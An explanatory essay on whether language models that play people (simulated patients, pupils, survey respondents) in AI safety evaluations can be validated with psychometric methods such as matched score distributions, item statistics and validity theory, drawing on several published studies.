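# Psychometric validation of simulated respondents in AI safety evaluations

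## Simulated respondents and the measurement ideas needed to judge them

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a test or questionnaire in the role of a person. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with another AI system. Chatbot safety evaluators sometimes use one model for both jobs. They write a description of a person (a persona), have the model fill in a questionnaire as that person, check that the score seems to fit the persona, and then have the same model talk to the chatbot they want to test. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure traits and abilities, provides the tools for checking the score.

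In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) used simulated patients to test Cady, a chatbot that helps young people with depression plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. They took five case descriptions of depressed patients from a clinic's training materials, wrote a mild, a moderate and a severe version of each, and varied traits such as age, openness to suggestions and attitude to chatbots. This gave 2,112 possible personas. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing each persona, filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire with totals from 0 to 27. A "moderate" persona had to score between 10 and 19 and a "severe" one 20 or more, and the researchers dropped any persona that scored outside its range. They drew 48 of the remaining personas, ran a session between each one and the chatbot, and gave the transcripts to ten psychotherapists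 to rate. Of the 48 sessions, 44 got the highest possible rating for message safety.

Simulated users may score like depressed people on a questionnaire without behaving like them in conversation, so a chatbot that is safe with simulated users may not be safe with patients. Kuhlmeier and colleagues also asked therapists how realistic their simulated users were, and the average rating was 3.75 on a seven-point scale. The therapists' main complaint was that the simulated users were "too willing to accept suggestions" and put up very little resistance. All 48 had passed a PHQ-9 check, which was a condition of inclusion, but the check did not detect this problem. The realism rating comes from a single question put to ten therapists, eight of them still in training, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure. But the excessive compliance matters because the simulated users are meant to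 test how a chatbot copes with difficult patients.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call the general form of this reasoning "validate-then-simulate". A researcher shows that model and human answers agree in one setting, then treats them as interchangeable in a related setting that has no human data. Hullman and colleagues argue that such partial checks cannot rule out systematic bias in the new setting, even under optimistic conditions. The pattern is common in safety work. For instance, Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, gave the Beck Depression Inventory to two depression personas, which scored 24 and 46 out of 63, before using them in conversations with the companion app Replika.

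### Why evaluators simulate people, and how they build them

Cost and speed are the obvious reasons to simulate respondents. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, paid each human participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, put the cost of 100 simulated test-takers at between $0.03 and about $14, depending on the model. Safety evaluations add an ethical reason. An untested chatbot may produce harmful messages, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues did not want depressed people to be the ones to discover them. They add that the low energy and motivation that come with depression make it hard for patients to sit through long evaluations. Protecting patients is probably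 the best argument for simulation, but it also makes simulation hard to check, because a proper check would need the reactions of those same patients.

The simplest persona is a one-line instruction. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses several, including one to act as a depressed user who has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy. Other researchers list demographic attributes. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that gender, age and race or ethnicity were the most common attributes. Only 35% of the studies discussed whether their personas represented any real population.

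A short persona leaves most details of the simulated person unspecified. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that "a 30-year-old man" describes a distribution of men, and that the model fills in the rest from the conversation that follows. In their example, a health coach that talks in technical terms may lead the model to simulate a serious athlete, while a vaguer coach may lead it to simulate someone less active. An evaluator comparing the two coaches would then be testing them on different people.

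One remedy is to describe each simulated person in more detail. Juneja and Lomidze used persona cards covering background, emotions and personality. Language models drafted the cards, and a clinical psychologist chose between them. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) has models write life stories in answer to prompts like "Tell me about yourself", then matches the stories to the demographics of a target population. Kang uses base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Kang argues that asking an assistant to role-play a user is the wrong approach because assistant training suppresses the ambiguity and variety of real users.

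Another remedy is to use what real people have said about themselves. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 US adults about their lives and views, and collected survey answers from the same people. A model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the main comparisons) then predicted each person's answers to General Social Survey questions whose answers it had not been shown.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's own |
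|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographic fields | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Many studies simulate respondents from demographic fields, which barely improve on predicting the same answer for everyone. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) instead describes personas built from users' conversations with chatbots. Blinded reviewers judged 87.9% of the simulated statements faithful to the persona, against 88.0% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the model stuck to its persona, but weaker evidence that it represented the user accurately, because the persona is itself a summary.

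Ability tests need a different kind of persona, since a capable model told to answer like a typical student tends to get too many questions right. Zhou and colleagues broke a 15-item test on subtracting fractions into five skills and told the model whether the simulated student had mastered each one, which gives 32 possible profiles.

Finally, a developer can fine-tune the model (train it further) on human data instead of describing a person in the prompt. The fine-tuned row in the table is one example. Another is UserLM, a model trained on real chatbot conversations to write the user's turns. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares UserLM with ordinary models prompted to be "a human user" or someone more specific, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes.

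### Where the "silicon sample" came from

The idea of replacing a survey sample with a model predates most of this work. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, turned the records of real US survey participants into short first-person descriptions, had GPT-3 continue them, and called the result a "silicon sample". GPT-3's training text does not come from a representative sample of voters, so they took the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey and used the model only to supply answers given a background. They defined "algorithmic fidelity" as how well the model's patterns of ideas and attitudes mirror those of human groups, and set four criteria for it: readers cannot tell the texts from human ones, readers can infer the background from the answer, the answer follows naturally from the prompt, and the relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior match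 those in human data. They did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual, and later work supports that caution. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in the European Social Survey. Depending on the model, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones, and the simulated answers correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with those of the matched person. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT 5.4, a newer model, still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

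### Classical test theory

An item is a single question or statement in a test or questionnaire, and the total score is the sum of a respondent's item scores. The construct is the thing the test is meant to measure, such as depression or reading ability, which nobody can observe directly. Classical test theory links the two with a very simple equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the true score (the person's average over many imagined repetitions of the test), and E is random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. If reliability is 0.8, 80% of the variation comes from differences in true scores and 20% from random error.

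The error term has a slightly odd meaning for a language model, because one can actually repeat the test. When Suchecki and Florès did so, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the same persona details leave unexplained. Running a persona many times therefore does not produce the range of people who would fit it.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) describes the two usual statistics for single items. Item facility is the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly, so a high facility means an easy item. For a questionnaire, the average answer plays the same role. Item discrimination is the correlation between test-takers' scores on the item and their scores on the whole test. If it is low, the item may be measuring something other than what the rest of the test measures.

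Researchers usually estimate reliability from a single sitting with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)

Here k is the number of items. When items are scored as right or wrong, an item with facility p has variance p(1 − p), and the formula is called KR-20.

Suppose a test has four items with facilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The item variances add up to 0.86. If a human group's total scores have a variance of 1.80, KR-20 is 4/3 × (1 − 0.86/1.80), or about 0.70. Suppose a simulated group has the same facilities, and so the same average total of 2.2, but nobody in it ever misses an easier item and gets a harder one right. The variance of the totals rises to 2.36 and KR-20 to 0.85. The simulated group looks better only because its answers lack the inconsistency of human answers. Something similar happens in practice. Park and colleagues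 found that the average absolute correlation between pairs of survey items was 0.12 among people and 0.36 among simulations built from demographic fields.

High reliability does not show that a test measures the right thing. That is a question of validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores. Clinicians have good evidence for using the PHQ-9 to screen people for depression, but using it to decide which language model personas may stand in for patients requires separate evidence.

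### Item response theory

Facility has an awkward property: it depends on who took the test. The same item looks easy in a strong class and hard in a weak one. Item response theory gets around this by placing people and items on a common scale and modeling the probability that a given person answers a given item correctly. Säuberli and colleagues use the three-parameter logistic model:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

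The person's ability is θ (theta), usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The other three letters describe the item:

- b is the difficulty, the point on the ability scale where the curve rises most steeply. A person whose ability equals b has a chance of success halfway between c and 1.
- a is the discrimination, which sets how steep the rise is. With a high a, a small difference in ability around b makes a large difference to the chance of success.
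- c is the guessing parameter, the chance that someone far too weak for the item gets it right anyway.

Suppose a four-option item has a = 1.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, and a fairly able person with θ = 1.5 attempts it. Then a(θ − b) = 1.2, e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75/1.30, or roughly 0.83. For a weaker person with θ = −1, the probability is about 0.36, not far above blind guessing.

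Many studies use the simpler one-parameter model, which drops guessing and gives every item the same discrimination, so only b differs between items. For questionnaires, related models treat θ as the severity of a symptom or the strength of an attitude.

Säuberli and colleagues consider it an important advantage that item parameters do not depend on the particular sample. But this holds only if the items relate to the construct in the same way in the groups being compared, a property known as measurement invariance. Invariance is often a fair assumption for two school classes, but whether it holds between people and language models is a large part of what researchers are trying to find out.

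### Four levels of agreement

"The simulated respondents match real people" can mean at least four things.

The loosest is agreement on total scores, meaning that the two groups have a similar average, spread or overall distribution. The PHQ-9 check in the opening case was looser still, as it only required each total to fall within a band. Two people can both score 12 on the PHQ-9, one because of poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite and trouble concentrating, the other because of low mood, loss of interest, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of self-harm. Anyone testing a chatbot for safety would want to know which of the two they had simulated. A good match between groups can also hide errors in how individuals are simulated. In the fractions study, the closest match to the human ability distribution came from a DeepSeek model given randomly assigned skill profiles, with an overlap of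 0.84, where 1 means identical. Yet its simulated students scored on average 2.8 points out of 15 higher than would be expected of real students with the same skills.

The next kind of agreement is on item statistics, which means that the same items are hard, or rarely endorsed, in both groups and separate high scorers from low scorers about equally well. These statistics can rank the items similarly in both groups yet differ in value. With the same random profiles, Mistral Small 3.2 produced pass rates that correlated at 0.76 with the human ones but were on average 31 percentage points lower.

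A stricter standard is agreement on whole response patterns, meaning the full set of answers each respondent gives. If every pattern were as common among the simulations as among people, the item statistics and total scores would have to match too. The 536 real students in the fractions data produced 267 different patterns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 5 without skill profiles and 133 with random ones. When Zhou and colleagues drew the profiles in the proportions found among the real students, the ability distribution and the pass rates both moved closer to the human ones, but the number of patterns fell to 56. Some of that drop is expected, since the realistic proportions put a third of the simulated students in a single profile. Still, it shows that totals and item statistics can improve while the variety of responses falls.

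The fourth level is agreement in behavior outside the test, which agreement within the test does not guarantee. In a safety evaluation, the criterion (the real-world outcome that the measure is supposed to predict) is what happens when people use the system under test. Park and colleagues found that adding interviews and survey answers to the demographic fields made their simulations much better at predicting survey answers, but no better at predicting what the same people did in economic games played for real money. The average error in the games was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.27 with demographic fields alone. A choice in such a game is also a single decision, whereas a session with Cady could run to 100 turns, with each of the chatbot's replies influencing what the simulated patient wrote next.

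## What a matching score distribution can prove in theory

Suppose a developer has built a chatbot that answers health questions and wants to know how often it will lead people to do something harmful. The developer gives a four-question test of medical knowledge to a sample of people and a group of simulated respondents, and finds that the score distributions match, meaning each total score is equally common in both groups. The developer then has the simulated respondents talk to the chatbot and counts how often harm results. Two small invented examples show how much this harm rate could still differ from the rate among real people.

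### Equal totals from opposite answers

In both groups, a fifth of the respondents get each total from 0 to 4. For the people, the questions get harder from 1 to 4, and nobody who misses a question gets a harder one right. A person with a total of 2 has therefore answered questions 1 and 2 correctly. The same rule holds for the simulated respondents, but with the order of difficulty reversed, so one with a total of 2 has answered questions 3 and 4 correctly.

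| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 correct | 80% | 20% |
| Question 2 correct | 60% | 40% |
| Question 3 correct | 40% | 60% |
| Question 4 correct | 20% | 80% |
| Average total | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of totals | 2 | 2 |
| KR-20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average and the variance agree because they depend only on the totals. KR-20 agrees because the four item variances, p(1 − p), are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 in both groups. These sum to 0.80, so KR-20 is 4/3 × (1 − 0.80/2) = 0.8. Item discrimination, measured as the correlation with the total, is also the same in both groups, at 0.71 for questions 1 and 4 and 0.87 for questions 2 and 3. Only the facilities differ, and they correlate at −1 between the groups.

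If question 1 asks whether it is safe to double a dose after missing one, four in five people would know the answer, but only one in five simulated respondents would. In a safety test with simulated users, a chatbot that gets this wrong would look far more dangerous than it is, and one that makes a mistake about question 4 would look far safer than it is.

Real data are never this extreme, but errors do cancel in totals. Wang, Zou and colleagues point out in *Not Yet* that if a model overstates one item and understates another, the scale's average can still resemble the human average. They compared human answers to two personality questionnaires with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, all now old models, and found that the models reproduced the broad patterns much better than the individual items.

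A model can produce a human-looking average even more crudely, by giving every item the same answer. Personality questionnaires contain reversed items, such as "tends to be quiet" on a scale of extraversion, which researchers flip before adding up the score. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything averages 3. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) reports that human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, a range that includes 3. The paper criticizes claims that models have personalities of their own, but the arithmetic is the same when a model plays a person. Converting totals into positions on an ability scale doesn't help, since the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

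### From test answers to harm

The developer could deal with this problem by comparing whole response patterns. But suppose even those match perfectly. The rate of harm among users of the chatbot is

harm rate = Σ P(x) · P(harm | x)

Here x is a test result, either a total score or a full pattern of answers. P(x) is the share of users who get that result, P(harm | x) is the share of those users who come to harm with the chatbot, and the sum runs over all possible results. A match on the test fixes P(x) but does not limit P(harm | x).

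Say the chatbot sometimes gives bad advice, and count it as harm when a user follows it. People who know less follow it more often, while the simulated users rarely follow it, whatever their score:

| Total on the test | Share of each group | People who follow bad advice | Simulated users who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
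| 4 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 5% |

The evaluation understates the harm by a factor of six, despite a perfect match on the test.

P(x) also does not depend on the chatbot, because the respondents take the test before they talk to it. If a developer compares two chatbots using the same simulated users, P(x) is the same for both, so any difference between them comes from P(harm | x). The questionnaire check does not test P(harm | x), which is the part of the formula that the evaluation is about.

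Simulated users could also get the average right by luck. If they followed bad advice 30% of the time at every total, the overall rate would be correct for this population. But if the chatbot's actual users were split evenly between totals of 0 and 1, they would follow bad advice 45% of the time, while the simulated users would still follow it 30% of the time.

Showing that a model usually predicts behavior correctly would also not be enough. Hullman and colleagues explain that even small errors can distort a comparison if they affect one side more than the other. They cite a demonstration in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In a safety evaluation, errors could distort the comparison if simulated users responded realistically to a polite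 chatbot but were too forgiving of a pushy one.

### What theories of validity would require

Psychologists have argued for a century about what justifies drawing conclusions about a person from a test score. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, stresses that the definition in the profession's official *Standards* treats the interpretation of a score and its proposed use as one idea. Having a simulated respondent stand in for a patient is a new use, and the main theories of validity would set different requirements for it.

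Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed traits such as anxiety, for which no single outcome can be the standard for judging a test. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of statements that tie it to other constructs and to observable behavior, such as the statement that people with the attribute "will, in situation X, act in manner Y", with some probability. Researchers then check predictions from the network. In their example, a test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, and with how tense their friends think they are. It should not correlate with social class, since that would suggest the test measures academic ambition instead.

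The same network of relationships would have to hold among simulated patients. Those with high PHQ-9 totals should presumably write less, expect less from an activity and turn down more suggestions than those with low totals, and these differences should be about as large as they are among real patients. Cady's simulated patients were too compliant, which contradicts a prediction of this kind.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which is a good analogy for a persona. A test can still be a valid measure of ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score. A prompt that describes a severely depressed person will raise the PHQ-9 total, but it may change the conversation that follows much less.

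Forty years later, Messick pointed out in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that scores depend on who is responding and in what setting, so whether their meaning carries over to another population is always an empirical question. He asked for evidence that scores relate to behavior outside the test as theory predicts, and that respondents arrive at their answers by the processes the theory assumes. A patient answers the PHQ-9's question about sleep by recalling the past two weeks, but a model has no such weeks to recall and may instead rely on what its training text contains about how depressed people fill in the form.

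Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for a related problem, in which respondents do well because the material is familiar, as when someone taking a reading test already knows the passage. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that a model's agreement with people on scenarios from its training data is a poor guide to its agreement on new ones. Of the 53 studies in a review they cite, only one compared model and human predictions on new scenarios. A well-known questionnaire like the PHQ-9 is among the most familiar test material, whereas a conversation with an unreleased chatbot is new.

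Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more practical procedure. One writes down every inference between the answers and the final decision, together with its assumptions, and asks how plausible each of them is. For the health chatbot, the argument might go like this:

1. The simulated respondents' totals correctly summarize their answers.
2. They would get similar totals on other questions about the same subject.
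3. In conversation with the chatbot, simulated users with a given total act like people with that total.
4. The harm rate among the simulated users is therefore a sound basis for deciding whether to release the chatbot.

A matching score distribution has little bearing on step 3. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on assessment in simulation and other settings, calls this kind of step "extrapolation", meaning the move from test performance to real-life performance. Messick warns that such arguments can leave out assumptions. One of Kane's examples was a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick objects that Kane never questioned using a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. The argument for the health chatbot has the same gap, as the reversed test answers showed.

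Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, thinks that theorists have made validity far too complicated. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, require only that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores is not enough. In Borsboom's example, thunder is louder when lightning is more intense because both depend on the same electrical discharge, but measuring the thunder does not measure the lightning.

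In a simulated patient, the persona text influences both the questionnaire answers and the messages to the chatbot, so the two can agree without the model containing depression or anything that works like it. On this account, the PHQ-9 total is at best a manipulation check, a test of whether the model took on the persona it was given. A safety evaluation doesn't require the model to be depressed, but whatever produces the answers must also shape the conversation in much the same way as depression does in patients.

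Another difficulty for the causal account is the argument by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that a causal claim based on differences between people does not apply to the individual person. Patients who are more depressed may turn down more suggestions, but we cannot infer from this how a particular patient will react as a conversation improves or worsens their mood. This matters because a chatbot for depression is meant to change a patient's mood.

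These theorists disagree sharply about what validity is, and the causal account is probably too strict for a tool that only has to predict behavior. But under any of their accounts, a developer would need evidence from outside the test before substituting simulated users for people.

### What a mismatch refutes and a match supports

Comparing scores is still worthwhile because a simulator can fail the comparison. In Borsboom's view, a match between theory and data merely corroborates the theory, while a serious discrepancy shows that something is wrong somewhere. If people average 2 out of 4 on the knowledge test and the simulated respondents average 3.8, the simulated respondents do not answer like the population they are meant to represent. The developer can learn this without exposing anyone to the chatbot.

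A mismatch between the score distributions can be hard to explain. Cronbach and Meehl note that a failed prediction may mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the study was badly designed. With simulated respondents, the model may be a poor stand-in, the questionnaire may not work on models, or the question format may have distorted the answers. A simulator could even produce the wrong scores and still give the right harm rate if its errors cancelled out. A mismatch therefore weakens the argument for using the simulator but does not prove that its harm rate is wrong.

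A match with human scores is stronger evidence that a simulator is good if a bad simulator would be unlikely to produce it. Sühr and colleagues draw on Meehl's idea that researchers should put a theory in "grave danger" by choosing tests it would probably fail if it were false. For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a simulator is good enough, and that a good simulator would match the human scores 90% of the time.

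| How often a bad simulator would match | Chance the simulator is good after a match | Chance it is good after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

With the easy test in the first row, a match barely changes the developer's opinion of the simulator, but a mismatch changes it a lot. With the harder test, both results are informative. If the developer rewrites the prompts or discards personas until the scores fit, nearly every simulator will pass, good or bad, so a match is almost no evidence that the simulator is good. The Cady evaluation came close to this with its PHQ-9 filter.

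Developers can make the comparison harder to pass by looking at individual items and response patterns as well as total scores. They can also use several quite different tests. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about varied kinds of behavior than to many predictions about similar kinds.

A match is most useful when the construct causes the behavior. Suppose people follow the chatbot's bad advice largely because they do not know it is bad. An evaluation whose simulated users know more than real people will then understate the harm. If the simulated users all scored 4 but otherwise behaved like people, they would follow the advice 10% of the time instead of 30%. Matching the scores removes this error, which is the best reason to match them.

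The benefit disappears if the score is unrelated to the behavior even among people, and developers cannot assume that the two are related. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

A person who does not know a fact during the test will usually not know it ten minutes later, but a model playing an ignorant person often does know the fact and must keep pretending not to. A simulated user could therefore get question 1 wrong and then, forty turns into a conversation, notice the chatbot's mistake about the same fact. Hullman and colleagues describe a related inconsistency, "potemkin understanding", in which a model does well on one test of a concept but badly on another that would be easy for any human who understood it.

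### The missing assumption

To get from matching scores to matching harm rates, a developer has to assume that simulated users who get test result x come to harm as often as people who get x when both use the system under test:

P(harm | x, simulated user) = P(harm | x, person), for every x that occurs

If this is true and the score distributions match, the two harm rates must be equal.

Measurement invariance cannot replace this assumption, because it does not establish how the construct relates to behavior in a conversation. Borsboom points out that even a test with invariant items will generally predict an outcome differently in each group when one group varies more on the construct than the other. This difference in variation would arise if simulated respondents differed from one another less than people do.

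A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. If a developer only wants to choose the safer of two chatbots, the simulated users' harm rates only need to put them in the same order as people's would. If the developer wants to show that a chatbot is safe enough, simulated users only need to come to harm at least as often as people, because their harm rate is then an upper limit on people's. But it is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether a simulator meets this condition. Cady's compliant simulated patients probably exaggerate the harm from a bad suggestion, but they would also miss any harm that arises when a patient refuses and the chatbot responds badly.

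All these assumptions concern what people do with a particular chatbot, so the evidence for them has to come at least partly from people using that chatbot or a very similar one. Simulation is still useful because researchers can use a small human sample to correct the results from a much larger simulated one.

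## Classical test theory checks of scores, spread and item statistics

The simplest way to check whether simulated respondents answer like people is to compare the two groups' classical test theory statistics on the same test. The researcher collects answers from the human population of interest and from the simulated respondents, who are not given the answer key, and scores both groups by the same rules. The researcher then compares the total scores, followed by the individual items.

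| Statistic | What a mismatch reveals | What a match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | The simulated group is too able or too weak | Very strong and very weak respondents who cancel out |
| Standard deviation of totals | Respondents are too alike or too different | A spread that the researcher wrote into the personas |
| Shape of the distribution | Missing low or high scorers | Which questions people get wrong |
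| Item facility | The wrong questions are hard | Who gets each question wrong |
| Item-total correlation | Items fail to separate strong from weak respondents | Whether the difference between strong and weak is the human one |
| Reliability | Answers are too consistent or too random | Wrong item difficulties, as the reversed test answers showed |

### Matching totals, mismatched items

Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026), in *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, used a 30-item English reading test from the testing company LANGUAGECERT and the answers of 671 people who took it. They asked GPT-4 to play test takers at given levels of the Common European Framework, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most proficient), and enter their answers in a spreadsheet.

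GPT-4 produced 50 respondents at each of the six levels in scenario 1, and 50 at each of the middle four in scenario 2. Scenario 3 had as many respondents at each level as the live test had people. Scenario 4 used those numbers too, and added a syllabus with the vocabulary, grammar and topics for each level. The last row of the table follows from the item facilities that Coniam and colleagues published.

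| | Live test | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 671 | 300 | 200 | 671 | 671 |
| Mean score | 56.8% | 58.6% | 70.3% | 64.6% | 55.4% |
| Standard deviation (out of 30) | 5.91 | 11.00 | 7.17 | 6.27 | 5.96 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with live item facilities | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Scenario 1's mean score is close to the human mean because two extremes cancel out. Its A1 respondents scored 5% and its C2 respondents 99%. The mismatch shows in the standard deviation, which is almost twice the human one.

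In scenario 4 the mean, the spread and the reliability (alpha) are all nearly the same as in the live test. Some of this is due to GPT-4's accuracy, since its average at each level came within 2.5 percentage points of the human one. The match in spread is less impressive than it looks, because differences between the levels account for about 90% of the variance in the live totals, and the researchers told GPT-4 how many respondents to put at each level. Once the level averages are about right, the standard deviation has to be about right too. The match in alpha adds almost no further evidence, because for right-or-wrong items alpha depends only on the number of items, their facilities and the standard deviation of the totals.

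Scenario 4 does poorly at the item level. Its facilities fall in four steps: 0.83 to 0.86 for the first six items, 0.70 to 0.73 for the next six, 0.45 to 0.54 for the next seven, and 0.31 to 0.37 for the last eleven. GPT-4 seems to have applied a set success rate to each block, on the assumption that questions get harder as a test goes on. The real test's items are not ordered by difficulty. For example, item 6 had a facility of 0.38 for people and 0.84 for the simulated test takers, while item 27 had 0.79 for people and 0.34 for the simulated test takers.

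Coniam and colleagues write that a small number of items diverged notably, which seems too kind. Ten of the 30 facilities were off by more than 0.20, and the average error was 0.15. Someone who guessed 0.57 for every item would have had an average error of 0.13, and even scenario 1, with its unrealistic population, managed 0.12. The constraints therefore improved the totals and did nothing for the accuracy of single items. The rise in the correlation from 0.40 to 0.45 is far too small to mean anything with 30 items. (Scenario 3 is hard to interpret, because its facilities average 0.55 and its reported mean score is 64.6%, and the two should be equal.)

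Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, gave 60 anesthesiology questions to clinical fellows (doctors in specialist training) and, 100 times each, to five then-current models. The fellows averaged 57% and the models between 58% and 85%. Item difficulties for three of the models correlated with the fellows' at only 0.28 to 0.29, and those for the two highest-scoring models did not correlate with them. The model that scored 58% must be one of the three, so its mean was within about a point of the fellows' even though its item difficulties correlated only weakly with theirs. With 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.28 is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.50.

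### Scores that are too high and too alike

Without constraints like those in the reading study, simulated test takers usually score too high. *Can Large Language Models Emulate Human Performance on Educational Assessments?* compares GPT-4o and GPT-5 with fourth-grade pupils who took the mathematics test of TIMSS 2011, an international school survey. Both models' simulated pupils scored too high and varied too little (variance compression), and both distortions were worse with GPT-5. Items looked easier than they are and separated strong from weak pupils less sharply. Telling the models which skills each pupil had mastered and something about the pupil's background increased the variation modestly but did not produce a human-like pattern.

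The TIMSS comparison also includes pupils simulated with a cognitive diagnostic model instead of a language model. This statistical model assigns each pupil a set of mastered skills and calculates the chance of a correct answer from the skills each item needs. Its simulated data closely matched the human score distribution and item properties. The comparison favours the statistical model if, as is usual, its parameters come from human answers to the same items. Still, the result suggests that a list of mastered skills can be enough to generate realistic answers, and that the language models did not answer in line with the list. The statistical model also fitted some of the language models' data adequately while recovering the wrong item parameters, so good fit is not evidence of human-like answers.

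Balog and Bakken (2026) show in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* how large the distortion can be. They used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to questions about short texts. They split the pupils by classroom into two halves, used one half as the target, and created a simulated pupil for each pupil in it to answer the same questions. Comparing the two halves shows how closely one group of real pupils matches another, a baseline that most such studies lack.

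In the table, the distance between score distributions is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

| Compared with the target pupils | Gap in mean score (points) | Distance between score distributions | Correlation of item facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.41 |
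| GPT-5.4, told to be a fifth-grader | 28.7 | 0.732 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, same prompt | 29.8 | 0.773 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, same prompt | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| Flash-Lite, four facts per text | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Flash-Lite, two facts per question | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.45 |

The target pupils got 69% of the questions right. The six models that Balog and Bakken prompted to act like a fifth-grader got between 96% and 99%, although the prompt said that the student "may not always answer correctly". Their scores are so tightly clustered near the top that random guessing produces a distribution closer to the human one.

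Random guessing also predicts item difficulty better than these prompts do, probably because guessing works better on some question formats than on others. A true-or-false question is easy to guess, while a question with several boxes to tick is nearly impossible to guess, and pupils found that format hardest too. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 with human item difficulty may therefore reflect only the format of the questions.

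The last two rows come from a method in which the model writes down a few facts from the text and then answers without seeing the text again. With four facts per text, the score distribution becomes fairly realistic, but the item difficulties barely improve. With two facts chosen for each question, the item difficulties improve more, but the scores stay far too high. A developer who looked only at total scores would therefore pick the four-fact version, even though the two-fact version better reproduces what pupils find hard.

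Balog and Bakken also tried a crude fix, flipping correct answers at random until the mean score matched the human mean. The correlation with human item difficulty then fell to about zero, because random errors are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones. If a safety evaluator made simulated users less knowledgeable this way, they would get a realistic number of questions wrong, but not the ones real users tend to get wrong.

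### Why assistants score too high and vary too little

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the first problem the "competence paradox". Developers train models to be broadly capable and to correct their own mistakes, and a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned. When it plays a novice, its errors tend to be superficial departures from an expert's reasoning, whereas a real pupil with a misconception makes the same mistake wherever that misconception applies. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls the same problem "competence leakage" and examines it in 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils talking to human teachers.

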